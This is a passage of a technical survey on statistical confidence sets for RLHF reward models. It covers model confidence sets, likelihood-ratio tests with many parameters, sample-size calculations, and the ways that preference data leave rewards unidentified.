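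The set is never empty, because the procedure never removes the last model. Suppose ten reward models score responses only by length, and each predicts 55% of held-out preferences correctly. All ten could stay in the set, and the set would not show that they predict poorly. Lewis and Battey point out that when Cox and Battey's set would be empty, the lowest-loss set contains several models that fit equally badly.

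A developer can recover some of this information by adding reference models to the list. One could be a reward function that rates all responses equally. If it stays in the confidence set, the data have not shown that any listed model beats guessing. Another could be the strongest reward model available. If it is the only model left in the set, none of the simpler candidates predicts as well, which is roughly what an empty set would have shown.

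The bootstrap version also requires the difference in loss between any two models to vary across observations. Two reward functions that differ only by an added constant always have the same loss, so they should share one entry on the list. Whether a model and a copy with doubled rewards should also share an entry depends on the loss, because doubling changes log loss but not accuracy.

### A gap in the proof, and smaller sets

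In *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, Kim and Ramdas (2025) report a fundamental gap in the 2011 proofs by Hansen and colleagues. The conditions in those proofs are stated for each fixed list of models, but the procedure applies its tests to lists that the data have already shortened.

For a short list and a fixed distribution, the gap in the argument looks easy to close. A list of ten models has only 1,023 non-empty sublists. On each one that still mixes best and inferior models, the chance of removing a best model tends to zero, so the sum of these chances does too, and the large-sample guarantee holds as stated. The objection is more serious for the finite-sample version of the theorem, where each sublist could add an error of up to $\alpha$, and for lists that grow with the data. It also matters when the differences in loss between models are about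 as small as the estimation error, since the chance of a wrong removal then need not vanish. Hansen and colleagues simulated differences of that size, with 10 to 100 models and a nominal level of 90%, and the best model stayed in the set in at least 96.9% of datasets.

Kim and Ramdas test each model separately instead of eliminating models in sequence. To decide whether model $i$ belongs in the set, they split the held-out data in half, use one half to pick the rival that looks best, and use the other for an ordinary one-sided t-test of whether model $i$ has a higher expected loss than that rival. If model $i$ is the best, no rival has a lower expected loss, so picking a poor rival weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of models and requires little more than losses with finite variance.

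Their sets are also close to as small as possible. The test reliably excludes model $i$ once its expected loss exceeds the lowest by much more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max(1, \log \tau)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of each half. Here $\tau$ counts the rivals that the analyst could mistake for the best although they have at most half of its advantage over model $i$. Kim and Ramdas prove that no valid method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, which is what "locally minimax optimal" means in the title.

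Kim and Ramdas tried their method on two classification competitions for students. In one, with 44 classifiers and 183 test items, the 2011 procedure kept 43 classifiers and theirs kept about 17. In the other, with 39 classifiers and 1,236 items, the 2011 procedure kept 37 and theirs kept 20. Their method keeps fewer partly because its guarantee is weaker. The main version includes each best model with probability 95%, whereas the 2011 procedure aims to include all of them at once. When five models tied for best in a simulation, the main version kept all five only about 80% of the time, and a corrected version did so about 96% of the time.

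### Checking the set as comparisons arrive

A developer who pays for labels in batches may want to recompute the set after each batch and stop once it is small enough. The 2011 guarantee does not cover this, because it applies only to a sample size chosen in advance. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, simulated 49 forecasters over 1,000 observations and updated the 2011 set after each observation. Its coverage fell to about 80%, below the nominal 90%.

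Arnold and colleagues' own sets remain valid at all times simultaneously, so the developer can stop whenever they like. The construction works like a bet. To test whether model $i$ is at least as accurate as model $j$, start with a stake of 1. Raise it by, say, 25% whenever $i$ is wrong and $j$ is right, and cut it by 25% in the opposite case. If $i$ is at least as accurate, the stake is not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method averages the stakes over all the rivals of model $i$, corrects for the number of models, and drops $i$ when the result reaches $1/\alpha$.

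This guarantee holds in finite samples, but the sets are larger. In the same simulation, the best forecaster never dropped out, and 8.4 models remained on average at the end. The basic method also needs a limit on how far two losses can differ. Accuracy has such a limit, but log loss has one only if the developer caps the reward difference within a pair. A cap of 5 limits the difference between two log losses to 5.

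"Best" also needs a careful definition when the data change over time. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster that is ideal from Monday to Saturday and slightly worse than some others on Sundays. It is still the best on average, but no forecaster is the best every day, so a confidence set for a forecaster that is best every day has nothing to cover. A reward model that is weaker on one kind of prompt would raise the same problem if prompts of that kind arrived in batches.

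### Comparing whole classes of models

A developer may care more about whether some simple kind of reward could do as well as a neural network than about particular fitted models. *Model Class Selection* extends the lowest-loss idea to this question by comparing classes of models, such as all rewards that are linear in ten named features and all rewards that a given network can represent. A class is best if it contains a model with the lowest expected loss, and the confidence set includes each best class with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

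One version tests every model in a class and rejects the class only if it rejects every model, which is infeasible for a neural network. The practical version fits one model per class and compares the fitted models on held-out data. It is valid in large samples if each fitted model comes close to the best in its class, up to a tolerance the analyst chooses.

This condition applies only to the class under test. If the linear class is the best, a badly trained network will not make it look worse. A developer can therefore reject the linear class after fitting the linear reward well, which is easy because logistic regression has no misleading local optima. Rejecting the network class would require evidence that training had found nearly the best network, which nobody knows how to provide.

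### Why this version suits trained networks

These procedures do not refer to a model's parameters, so the list can mix a reward model based on Gemma, another based on Llama, a rule that counts factual errors, and ten copies of one network trained with different seeds. The candidates need not be nested, and it does not matter if many settings of a network's weights give the same predictions. Kim and Ramdas mention language models from different companies as a possible application.

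The held-out data must be separate from the training data. Hansen and colleagues warn that their assumptions can fail when forecasts rest on estimated parameters, and they suggest estimating the parameters once, on earlier data, and then treating them as fixed. Another version of their method uses the same data for fitting and comparison, with a penalty for overfitting, but it refits every model on each bootstrap sample. Their simulations used 1,000 samples, and retraining a large reward model that many times would be impractical. With fixed parameters, the result applies to the particular trained networks and not to the training procedure, so another training run would produce a new candidate model.

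Comparisons that share a prompt are correlated, so the developer should put all of a prompt's comparisons in either the training data or the held-out data. The developer can also average the losses over each prompt's comparisons to get one observation per prompt.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose that two reward models disagree about which response wins in 20% of held-out pairs. On those pairs exactly one of them matches the person's choice, and on all the others their errors are the same. The difference in loss is therefore 1 or −1 in 20% of pairs and 0 in the rest, with a variance of about 0.2. With $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the accuracy gap is

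$$\sqrt{0.2/n}.$$

For 2,000 pairs this is 1 percentage point, so the 5% test removes a model only if the observed gap exceeds about 2 points.

Now let the true gap be 0.6 points. One model is right in 10.3% of all pairs where the other is wrong, and the reverse happens in 9.7%. Telling them apart is like detecting that a coin lands heads 51.5% of the time, when only one pair in five provides a toss. The gap reaches the 5% threshold when

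$$0.006 = 1.96\sqrt{0.2/n}, \qquad n \approx 21{,}000.$$

Even then, the test removes the worse model only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The developer needs about 44,000 pairs for an 80% chance of removing it. With the betting method, a typical stake would take about 33,000 pairs to reach 20, even with a well-chosen bet of 3% and no correction for the number of models. With bets of 25%, the stake would tend to shrink, because the losses would outweigh the slight advantage.

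If the models disagreed on only 5% of pairs, the same gap would reach the threshold with about 5,300 pairs. An analyst who compared two accuracies near 75% as if they came from separate samples would need about 40,000.

These numbers are small compared with the 26 million preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. But a developer with 2,000 expert judgements has too little data to reach them, so the set will usually keep both models.

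### Equal loss on the held-out pairs only

Expected loss is an average over pairs like those in the held-out data. If length and politeness nearly always go together in those pairs, the length and politeness rewards from the earlier example will have almost the same loss. Both will probably stay in the confidence set, although they score long, curt answers differently.

A large held-out sample can even remove the safer model. Suppose one pair in 1,000 contains a long, curt answer, and reward A gets all of these pairs wrong while reward B gets them right. This lowers A's accuracy by only 0.1 points relative to B's. If A gains 0.7 points over B on the other pairs, its overall accuracy is 0.6 points higher, and with enough pairs the lowest-loss set will contain only A. The set's coverage is correct because A has the lowest expected loss, but a policy trained on A could produce mostly the kind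 of answer that A scores incorrectly.

The developer could instead collect new judgements on the policy's responses and compute the loss on those judgements. The guarantee would then apply to the responses the policy wrote at that point, but further training would change its responses again.

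## Theory: coverage when the number of parameters grows with the data

The number of parameters in a reward model affects a likelihood-ratio set but not a lowest-loss set. The likelihood-ratio set's thresholds come from Wilks' theorem, which assumes that the number of parameters $p$ stays fixed while the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The last layer of a reward model can have thousands of weights, and developers with more data tend to fit larger models. Coverage therefore depends on how fast $p$ grows relative to $n$. If $p$ grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$, the usual thresholds remain correct in large samples, at least in the settings statisticians have worked out. If $p$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the thresholds are too low, so the test rejects true models too often.

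### Growth slower than $n^{2/3}$

For large $d$, a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom is close to normal, with mean $d$ and variance $2d$. If a true model leaves out $d$ superfluous parameters and $d$ grows with the data, the counterpart of Wilks' theorem is therefore

$$\frac{\Lambda - d}{\sqrt{2d}} \;\xrightarrow{\;d\;}\; N(0,1).$$

The 95% threshold becomes about $d + 1.645\sqrt{2d}$. For $d = 100$ this is 123.3, close to the exact chi-square value of 124.3.

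The approximation requires $\Lambda$ to be very accurate. For $d = 4{,}000$ the standard deviation is 89, about 2% of the mean. If $\Lambda$ were 2% too large on average, a nominal 95% set would contain the true model about 77% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues state that their set has correct coverage when $p$ grows, but they do not prove it. They cite earlier results by Portnoy, Fan and Peng, Spokoiny and others for different settings, including exponential families, survival data and penalised likelihood. Portnoy's result requires $p^{3/2}/n \to 0$ and covers hypotheses that fix every parameter, so it does not cover the test of a smaller reward model, which leaves some weights free. Spokoiny's results are probably the best starting point for a reward model, because they cover fairly general families and give explicit bounds on the approximation error. Someone would still have to check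 their conditions for logistic regression on feature differences.

The theorem that Zheng and colleagues do prove under $p = o(n^{2/3})$ is about models that omit a true feature. For such a model, with omitted signal $\delta$,

$$\frac{\Lambda - (d + \delta)}{\sqrt{2d + 4\delta}} \;\xrightarrow{\;d\;}\; N(0,1).$$

This describes how far wrong models lie from the threshold, so it is relevant to the length of the list but not to coverage. The theorem also assumes the omitted weights are not too small and the data are independent vectors from an exponential family with one parameter per coordinate. Logistic regression does not have this form. Zheng and colleagues say the result could be extended to other models but do not extend it.

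The formula does show that extra parameters weaken the test even when coverage is correct. Suppose a candidate omits one true feature and the omitted signal is 20. If the full model has only that one extra feature, the chi-square test rejects the candidate about 99% of the time. Adding 3,999 irrelevant features to the full model lowers the rejection rate to about 8%, because their noise hides the signal. A developer who tests a simple reward against thousands of activations may therefore keep it only because the test is weak.

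### When every item meets every other

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own parameter, so $p$ grows with the number of items. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions*, study $N$ items when every pair meets at least once and at most a fixed number of times. One item serves as the reference and has merit zero, which leaves $N-1$ free merits. The hypothesis is either that $r$ of the merits have stated values or that they are all equal. In both cases

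$$\frac{\Lambda - r}{\sqrt{2r}} \;\xrightarrow{\;d\;}\; N(0,1) \quad \text{as } r \to \infty.$$

If all the merits stay within a fixed range, $r$ only has to grow faster than $(\log N)^4$. If the merits spread out as items are added, $r$ must grow faster than that.

The usual threshold works here because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of parameters. If each pair is compared once, 200 items have 199 free merits and 19,900 comparisons. In general $p$ grows like $n^{1/2}$, well below $n^{2/3}$. In simulations with 200 to 1,000 items, tests at the 5% level rejected true hypotheses between 3.4% and 6.1% of the time. The approximation was also good for 30 items with each pair compared three times, a schedule modelled on professional basketball.

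When the number of tested merits stays fixed, Yan and colleagues prove that the test of equality has the ordinary chi-square limit. They also report that this limit fails when the hypothesis sets the merits to specified values, even if those values are all zero. The zero case is hard to reconcile with their theorem. The reference item, item 1, has merit zero, so the hypothesis that items 2 and 3 have merit zero means that all three items have equal merit. $\Lambda$ does not depend on which item serves as the reference, so the theorem about equality should apply.

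Yan, Li and colleagues (2012) warn in an earlier version of the work, *High-dimensional Wilks phenomena in the Bradley-Terry model*, that the theorem may not hold if many pairs are never compared. Language-model data normally has many such pairs.

### Most responses appear in one comparison

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. In a chatbot arena, people vote between answers from two language models, and the items being compared are the language models. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, each response is an item and typically appears in only one comparison. $N$ responses then yield $N/2$ comparisons, but consistent estimation of $N$ separate rewards requires at least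 on the order of $N \log N$. With 10,000 responses, the developer has 5,000 comparisons, while $N \log N$ is about 92,000.

If each response had its own reward parameter, the maximum likelihood estimate would not exist, because each pair has one winner and raising the winner's reward always improves the fit.

Reward models avoid this by computing rewards from features that all responses share. If the reward is linear in fixed features, $p$ is the number of features. Its size relative to $n$ still matters, but how often each response appears no longer does.

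For a neural network on top of fixed features, Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, provided that training comes close enough to the best fit. Apart from logarithms, their error bound shrinks like

$$n^{-s/(s+p)},$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the true reward. With $s = 4$ and 4,096 features the exponent is $-1/1025$, so it takes $2^{1025}$ times as many comparisons to halve the bound. Networks may learn much faster than this in practice. The theorem also concerns prediction error and does not give the distribution of $\Lambda$, so it provides no threshold for a confidence set.

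### When parameters are a fixed fraction of the data

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, found the correct distribution for one case in which Wilks' theorem fails. They let $p/n$ tend to a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2 and prove that

$$\Lambda \;\xrightarrow{\;d\;}\; f(\kappa)\,\chi^2_d, \qquad f(\kappa) > 1.$$

The factor $f(\kappa)$ comes from a pair of equations that can be solved numerically. It is about 1.5 when $\kappa = 0.3$ and approaches 1 as $\kappa$ falls to zero.

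The theorem makes strong assumptions. The features are Gaussian, though they may be correlated. Every true weight is zero, so both outcomes are equally likely. The number of tested weights $d$ stays fixed while $p$ and $n$ grow.

The extra factor comes from overfitting. With many weights, the estimates scatter more widely than the classical formula predicts. The fitted probabilities also move towards 0 and 1, where the log-likelihood curves less. The weaker curvature offsets only part of the extra scatter, so $\Lambda$ is too large on average.

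Sur and colleagues simulated 400 datasets with 4,000 observations and 1,200 features, none of which had any effect. They tested each feature separately, which gave 480,000 p-values. The standard test rejected 11.1% of the time at the 5% level and 0.75% of the time at the 0.1% level. The Bartlett correction, an older adjustment for small samples, reduced the 11.1% to 7.0%. Dividing $\Lambda$ by the new factor reduced it to 5.0%.

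A small factor can do a lot of damage when a test covers many weights at once. Suppose that the factor is 1.2 and the analyst uses the ordinary 95% thresholds:

| Weights that the true model sets to zero | Coverage at a nominal 95% |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 90% |
| 20 | about 84% |
| 100 | about 62% |

This happens because the mean of a chi-square variable grows like $d$, while its standard deviation grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. A 20% increase in $\Lambda$ adds 1 to the mean for 5 weights, which is a third of a standard deviation, but adds 20 for 100 weights, which is 1.4 standard deviations. These figures are calculated from the limiting distribution. The theorem holds $d$ fixed, so it does not guarantee that the same factor applies when $d$ is a large share of $p$. That case matters for confidence sets because a true model with few features sets nearly all the weights to zero.

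Real preferences also depend on at least some features, which violates the assumption that all weights are zero. An analyst therefore could not expect dividing $\Lambda$ by the published factor to give exact coverage for a reward model.

### Separable data

Preference data are separable if some set of weights gives the preferred response the higher reward in every comparison. Scaling up these weights always makes every observed choice more probable. The log-likelihood therefore rises towards zero without reaching it, so no maximum likelihood estimate exists.

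A reward model can fit every preference label perfectly even if its features have nothing to do with the preferences. Sur and colleagues show that, for coin-flip outcomes and Gaussian features, such a perfect fit (separable data) almost always exists in large samples if $p/n$ is above 1/2 and almost never does if it is below. A reward with 4,096 features can therefore usually match 8,000 coin flips perfectly. The log-likelihood of the full model is then essentially zero, while that of a model with no features is $8000 \log \tfrac12$. This gives $\Lambda \approx 11{,}090$, far above the 95% threshold of about 4,250, so the test would reject the model with no features even though it is true.

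Real effects make separation easier, because the true weights already rank most pairs correctly. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated their search algorithm on an example with 200 observations and 100 features, so $p/n$ was 1/2, and five of the features had strong effects. Most such datasets are probably separable, so the share of sampled models that passed the test is weak evidence about how the method would behave with a valid threshold.

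In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large weights, so the weights stay finite. But the fitted reward is then not the maximum likelihood estimate, and neither Wilks' theorem nor the rescaled version applies to it. Zheng and colleagues suggest penalised likelihood for future work on larger models.

### A reward model with 4,096 features

Suppose a developer freezes a language model with 4,096 features per response, such as LLaMA 7B or Mistral 7B, and fits a linear reward to 22,000 comparisons. Then $p/n$ is 0.19, and $p$ is well above $n^{2/3}$, which is about 785. For this $p/n$, the equations of Sur and colleagues give a factor of roughly 1.25. Under their assumptions, a 5% test of a single weight would reject a true null hypothesis about 8% of the time, and a 5% joint test of 100 weights would do so about half the time.

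The confidence set needs a test of nearly all 4,096 weights at once. The Bartlett correction gives a rough idea of what would happen. If no feature matters and all observations have similar influence on the fit, dropping one weight from a model with $j$ features adds about $1 + j/n$ to $\Lambda$ on average. Dropping all $p$ weights one after another therefore adds about

$$p + \frac{p^2}{2n}.$$

The chi-square approximation includes only the first term. Dividing the second by the standard deviation $\sqrt{2p}$ gives the size of the error:

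$$\frac{p^2/(2n)}{\sqrt{2p}} = \frac{p^{3/2}}{2\sqrt{2}\,n}.$$

This also explains the exponent in Portnoy's condition, because the error vanishes exactly when $p^{3/2}/n \to 0$. For 22,000 comparisons the formula gives:

| Features | Average excess in $\Lambda$ | Excess in standard deviations | Rough coverage at a nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 94% |
| 785 | 14 | 0.35 | 90% |
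| 1,500 | 51 | 0.93 | 76% |
| 4,096 | 381 | 4.2 | below 1% |

So $n^{2/3}$ is not a safe limit on $p$ for a particular dataset. At $p = n^{2/3}$ the error is 0.35 standard deviations for any $n$, and $p$ has to be well below that for coverage to be close to 95%. The calculation is rough, but a more accurate one would not improve the result in the last row. At a ratio of 0.3, the Bartlett formula gives a factor of about 1.3 instead of the correct 1.5, so it understates the problem.

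With a million comparisons, the error for 4,096 features falls to 0.09 standard deviations and coverage is again about 94%. With the 26 million pairs used for Skywork-Reward-V2, $n^{2/3}$ is about 88,000, far above 4,096, and the error is negligible. So for a frozen language model, the number of features is a problem with small sets of expert judgements but not with the largest preference datasets.

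None of the theorems above covers training the whole network. The Skywork models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, or roughly 23 to 300 for every comparison.

### Choosing features and testing models on the same data

An analyst can reduce $p$ by screening the features before the test. But if the screening and the test use the same comparisons, the test rejects the true model too often, as it does after fine-tuning on those comparisons.

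Suppose an analyst has 1,000 irrelevant, uncorrelated features and keeps the ten that seem to improve the fit most. A typical irrelevant feature adds about 1 to $\Lambda$, but the best 1% add about 8.4 each, because the analyst picked them for fitting the noise in these data. Testing the true model against a full model that contains the true features and these ten therefore gives $\Lambda \approx 84$. The 95% threshold for ten parameters is 18.3, so the test will almost certainly reject the true model. On new comparisons, the same ten features would add only about 10 in total, and the test would work as intended.

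**Sample splitting.** Choosing the features on one part of the data and testing models on the rest removes the bias, but it has two drawbacks. With less data for choosing features, the analyst is more likely to discard a true feature, and then none of the models tested can be the true one. With less data for testing, the chi-square approximation is worse. Battey and colleagues point out that this second drawback arises in logistic regression but not in Gaussian linear regression, where the F-test is exact. A developer with many millions of comparisons could fine-tune the network on most of them, freeze it, and test the last layer on a million others.

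**Conditional tests.** The tests that Battey and colleagues propose need no larger model for comparison, so the analyst can use all the data for both steps. Their test for Gaussian linear regression uses the residuals, the part of the outcomes that the candidate's features do not explain. If the candidate is correct, the residual vector is equally likely to point in any direction orthogonal to those features. A single direction is not enough to test this, so the analyst adds artificial noise to the outcomes to create several independent copies, each noisier than the original. If the candidate omits a true feature, the residuals of the copies tend to point the same way, and a standard test can detect the clustering.

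In their simulations, this method kept the true model more often than sample splitting when data were scarce and effects were weak. When effects were strong, splitting gave smaller sets at similar coverage.

When the logistic version is applied to preferences, a candidate reward might use length and number of errors. The analyst adds up the differences in length between preferred and rejected responses, does the same for errors, and then considers every other way of assigning winners to the pairs that leaves both totals unchanged. If the candidate is correct, all these assignments are equally probable, whatever the weights on length and errors. The analyst can then check whether the real choices look unusual among them, for example because polite responses win more often than in almost all the alternatives.

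This could work for features that are small whole numbers, such as error counts, although the assignments are hard to compute. It would be useless for a language model's activations, because with thousands of real-valued features, practically no other assignment gives exactly the same totals.

*Repro Samples Method for High-dimensional Logistic Model* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a confidence set for logistic regression with more features than observations, without splitting the data or screening features. Each outcome depends on whether a linear score plus random noise from a known distribution is positive. If the analyst knew the noise that produced the data, the true model would be much easier to find. The method therefore generates many artificial noise vectors and uses them to find candidate models that could have produced the observed outcomes. With high probability, these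 candidates include the true model. For each candidate, the analyst simulates new outcomes and rejects the candidate if a summary of the real data differs too much from the simulated summaries.

Simulation could also correct the ordinary likelihood ratio test. For a candidate with few features, a developer could fit its weights, generate new preferences from the fitted model, and recompute $\Lambda$ many times. A threshold computed from the simulated values would replace the chi-square threshold. This should work well because a few weights are easy to estimate, even if the full model has thousands. Each simulation requires refitting the full model, which is feasible for a last layer but not for a whole network. The features must also come from other data, and the full model must have a maximum likelihood estimate.

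The method of Hou and colleagues works with much weaker effects than screening requires, but they must still be strong enough to distinguish the true model from others. It also assumes that the true weights are unique, which Hou and colleagues ensure by requiring that no combination of features is zero with positive probability. In preference data the features are differences between two responses, so if length is a feature, the condition fails when the responses in some pairs have the same length.

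## Theory: reward functions that no number of comparisons can separate

Some methods for building confidence sets assume that the true weights are unique. Preference data often cannot supply that, even in unlimited amounts, because many reward functions imply exactly the same preference probabilities. The identified set contains all of them. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and $r^*$ is the true reward, the set is

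$$\{\, r : r(x,y) - r(x,y') = r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y') \ \text{ for every pair in the support} \,\}.$$

Only these differences affect the data.

A large identified set isn't necessarily a problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward in the set leads to the same result, which in policy training is the policy. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) reports that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward, which is safe only when this condition holds.

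### A constant for each prompt

Take any function $b(x)$ of the prompt and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. People compare responses to the same prompt, so $b(x)$ cancels from every preference probability. To see that it also cancels from the trained policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

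Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into the penalised objective gives, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tau \log Z(x) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Adding $b(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{b(x)/\tau}$. These factors cancel, so $\pi^*$ stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this result as a lemma and uses it to train the policy without a separate reward model.

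In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) works through the choice between keeping and replacing an engine. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. Inferring the rewards from the optimal policy gives 0.24 and −1.26. Both are 0.76 too low, but the gap between them is still 1.5, and the choice depends only on that gap.

The constant does cause problems when a developer combines several reward models by taking the lowest score for each response. Suppose model 1 scores response $a$ at 2 and response $b$ at 0, while model 2 scores $b$ 1 point higher than $a$. If model 2's scores are 10 for $a$ and 11 for $b$, the lowest scores are model 1's, and $a$ wins. If they are −10 and −9, the lowest scores are model 2's, and $b$ wins. The two versions of model 2 fit any preference data equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) makes this point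 about minimums and medians. Averaging avoids the problem because a constant added to one model's scores shifts the average for every response to the prompt by the same amount.

That paper's remedy is a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ during training, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Model 1 then gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 1 and −1, model 2 gives them −0.5 and 0.5, and $a$ has the higher minimum. The penalty makes the answer reproducible, but the answer still depends on where the zero is. If both models instead gave $b$ a score of zero, the minimums would be −1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and $b$ would win.

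Absolute thresholds have the same weakness. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study policies that must give a protected group at least a minimum average reward. Adding a per-prompt constant to the reward can change whether a policy meets that minimum, but it doesn't change the policy's improvement over the reference policy, so a threshold on improvement avoids the problem.

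### Reward moved from one step to another

Some reward functions score each step of a sequence, such as each word of a response or each action of an agent, while people compare only whole sequences. Suppose a response has two sentences, and one reward function gives 3 points to the first and 0 to the second. Another gives 1 point to the first sentence and adds 2 points to the score of whatever sentence follows it. Every complete response has the same total under both, so no comparison of complete responses can distinguish them.

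The general form is potential shaping. If $s$ is the situation before a step and $s'$ the one after it, the new reward for the step is

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\Phi$ is any function that is zero once the task has ended. When the discounted rewards are added up, every intermediate $\Phi$ cancels and only the one for the starting situation remains. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of whole sequences determine the reward up to shaping of this kind, with $\Phi$ equal in all starting situations, and up to arbitrary rewards for steps that can never occur. If people also compare fragments of any length, down to single steps, only the rewards for impossible steps remain free.

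Shaping changes the scores of individual steps without changing the best policy, so it matters to anyone who uses those scores. *Se-DPO* (2026) weights words during training according to a word-level reward. It notes that this reward is not unique and adopts one convention to make the weights reproducible. A chart showing which words raised a response's score would also depend on such a convention.

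Comparisons leave the rewards for impossible steps undetermined, which is harmless only while those steps stay impossible. If the developer later gives the agent a new tool, the old comparisons contain no information about the reward for using it.

### The size of reward differences

The Bradley–Terry formula sets the noise in people's choices to a fixed level. With an unknown noise level $s$, the probability is

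$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{s}\right),$$

and doubling both the rewards and $s$ leaves it unchanged. A 73% preference could mean a gap of 1 judged with noise 1 or a gap of 2 judged with noise 2. The ranking of responses is the same in both cases, but the optimal policy is not. With $\tau = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^2 \approx 7$ if the gap is 1, and by $e^4 \approx 55$ if it is 2. A developer who tunes $\tau$ by hand corrects for this without noticing.

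When a developer adds two rewards, their relative scale can change which response is best. Suppose response $a$ scores 1 point higher than response $b$ on helpfulness but 1.5 points lower on safety, so $b$ has the higher total. If the people who judged helpfulness were twice as noisy as assumed, the true helpfulness gap is 2 points, and $a$ has the higher total.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own mean reward and noise level, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both. It therefore adds a second kind of label, which records whether a response exceeds each of two fixed standards. If 84% of judgements put a response above a standard of 0 and 50% put it above a standard of 1, its mean reward and standard deviation must both be 1.

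Noise of a known form is useful here. If people always chose the better outcome, comparisons would give only the order of the outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action yields a reward of 0 and a risky one yields either −10 or some prize, with equal chances. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9, yet noiseless comparisons of the outcomes are identical in both cases. With Bradley–Terry noise, people would choose 0 over the prize about 17 times in a million if it is 11 and 123 times in a million if it is 9. Unlimited data would therefore determine the prize, but a realistic dataset might not.

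### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people compare only $a$ and $b$. If $a$ wins 73% of the time, then

$$r(a) - r(b) = \log\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

The reward of $c$ can be any number, so $c$ may be the best response or the worst. Set $r(b) = 0$, let the reference policy choose each response a third of the time, and let $\tau = 1$. The optimal policy is then:

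| Reward of $c$ | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Share of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 72.8% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

If the true value is −4 and the developer uses a reward function that sets it to 5, the policy earns an average true reward of −3.9 instead of 0.7. No number of further comparisons of $a$ and $b$ would reveal the mistake.

Comparisons that link the items remove this ambiguity. If people also compare $b$ with $c$, and $b$ wins 73% of the time, then $r(c) = -1$, and the model predicts that $a$ beats $c$ 88% of the time although nobody compared them. A global ranking needs chains of comparisons connecting all the items, and *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) cites the classical result that these chains are also enough to identify the rewards, up to the usual additive constant.

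A disconnected set of comparisons is different from a lopsided one. If $a$ beats $b$ in all ten comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, but with more comparisons $b$ will eventually win one and the estimate will exist. More comparisons of the same pairs do not help with $c$, because none of them connects it to $a$ or $b$.

Normalising the rewards does not determine $r(c)$ either. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) uses the common convention that all rewards sum to zero. In the example this leaves $r(a) = t$, $r(b) = t - 1$ and $r(c) = 1 - 2t$ for any $t$, so $r(c)$ can still take any value. Fitting software still returns a number for it. With a slight penalty on the squared rewards, the software places $c$ halfway between $a$ and $b$. This placement comes entirely from the penalty, although it looks like a cautious estimate.

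Reward differences are also hard to estimate when only a long chain of comparisons connects two responses. With 100 comparisons of an evenly matched pair, the standard error of the reward difference is 0.2. For two responses at the ends of a chain of ten such pairs, it is 0.63, because the errors accumulate along the chain. More data can fix this, though, and a confidence set would at least show the uncertainty.

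People compare only a handful of the possible responses a language model could give to a prompt. The penalty for leaving the reference policy gives some protection against reward errors on the rest. Suppose the reference policy produces $c$ once in a million times, and a fitted reward wrongly puts $c$ 5 points above everything else. The trained policy produces $c$ about 0.015% of the time with $\tau = 1$, but almost always with $\tau = 0.2$. Protection is complete only if the reference probability of $c$ is exactly zero, and language models rarely assign zero probability to any text.

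In practice, shared features supply the missing information about $c$. If the reward depends only on length and number of errors, and the comparisons determine both weights, they also determine the reward of $c$. That inference is only as reliable as the assumption that no other features affect the reward.

### Not knowing how people choose

When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual assumption is that they add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the higher total, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose an alternative called regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one:

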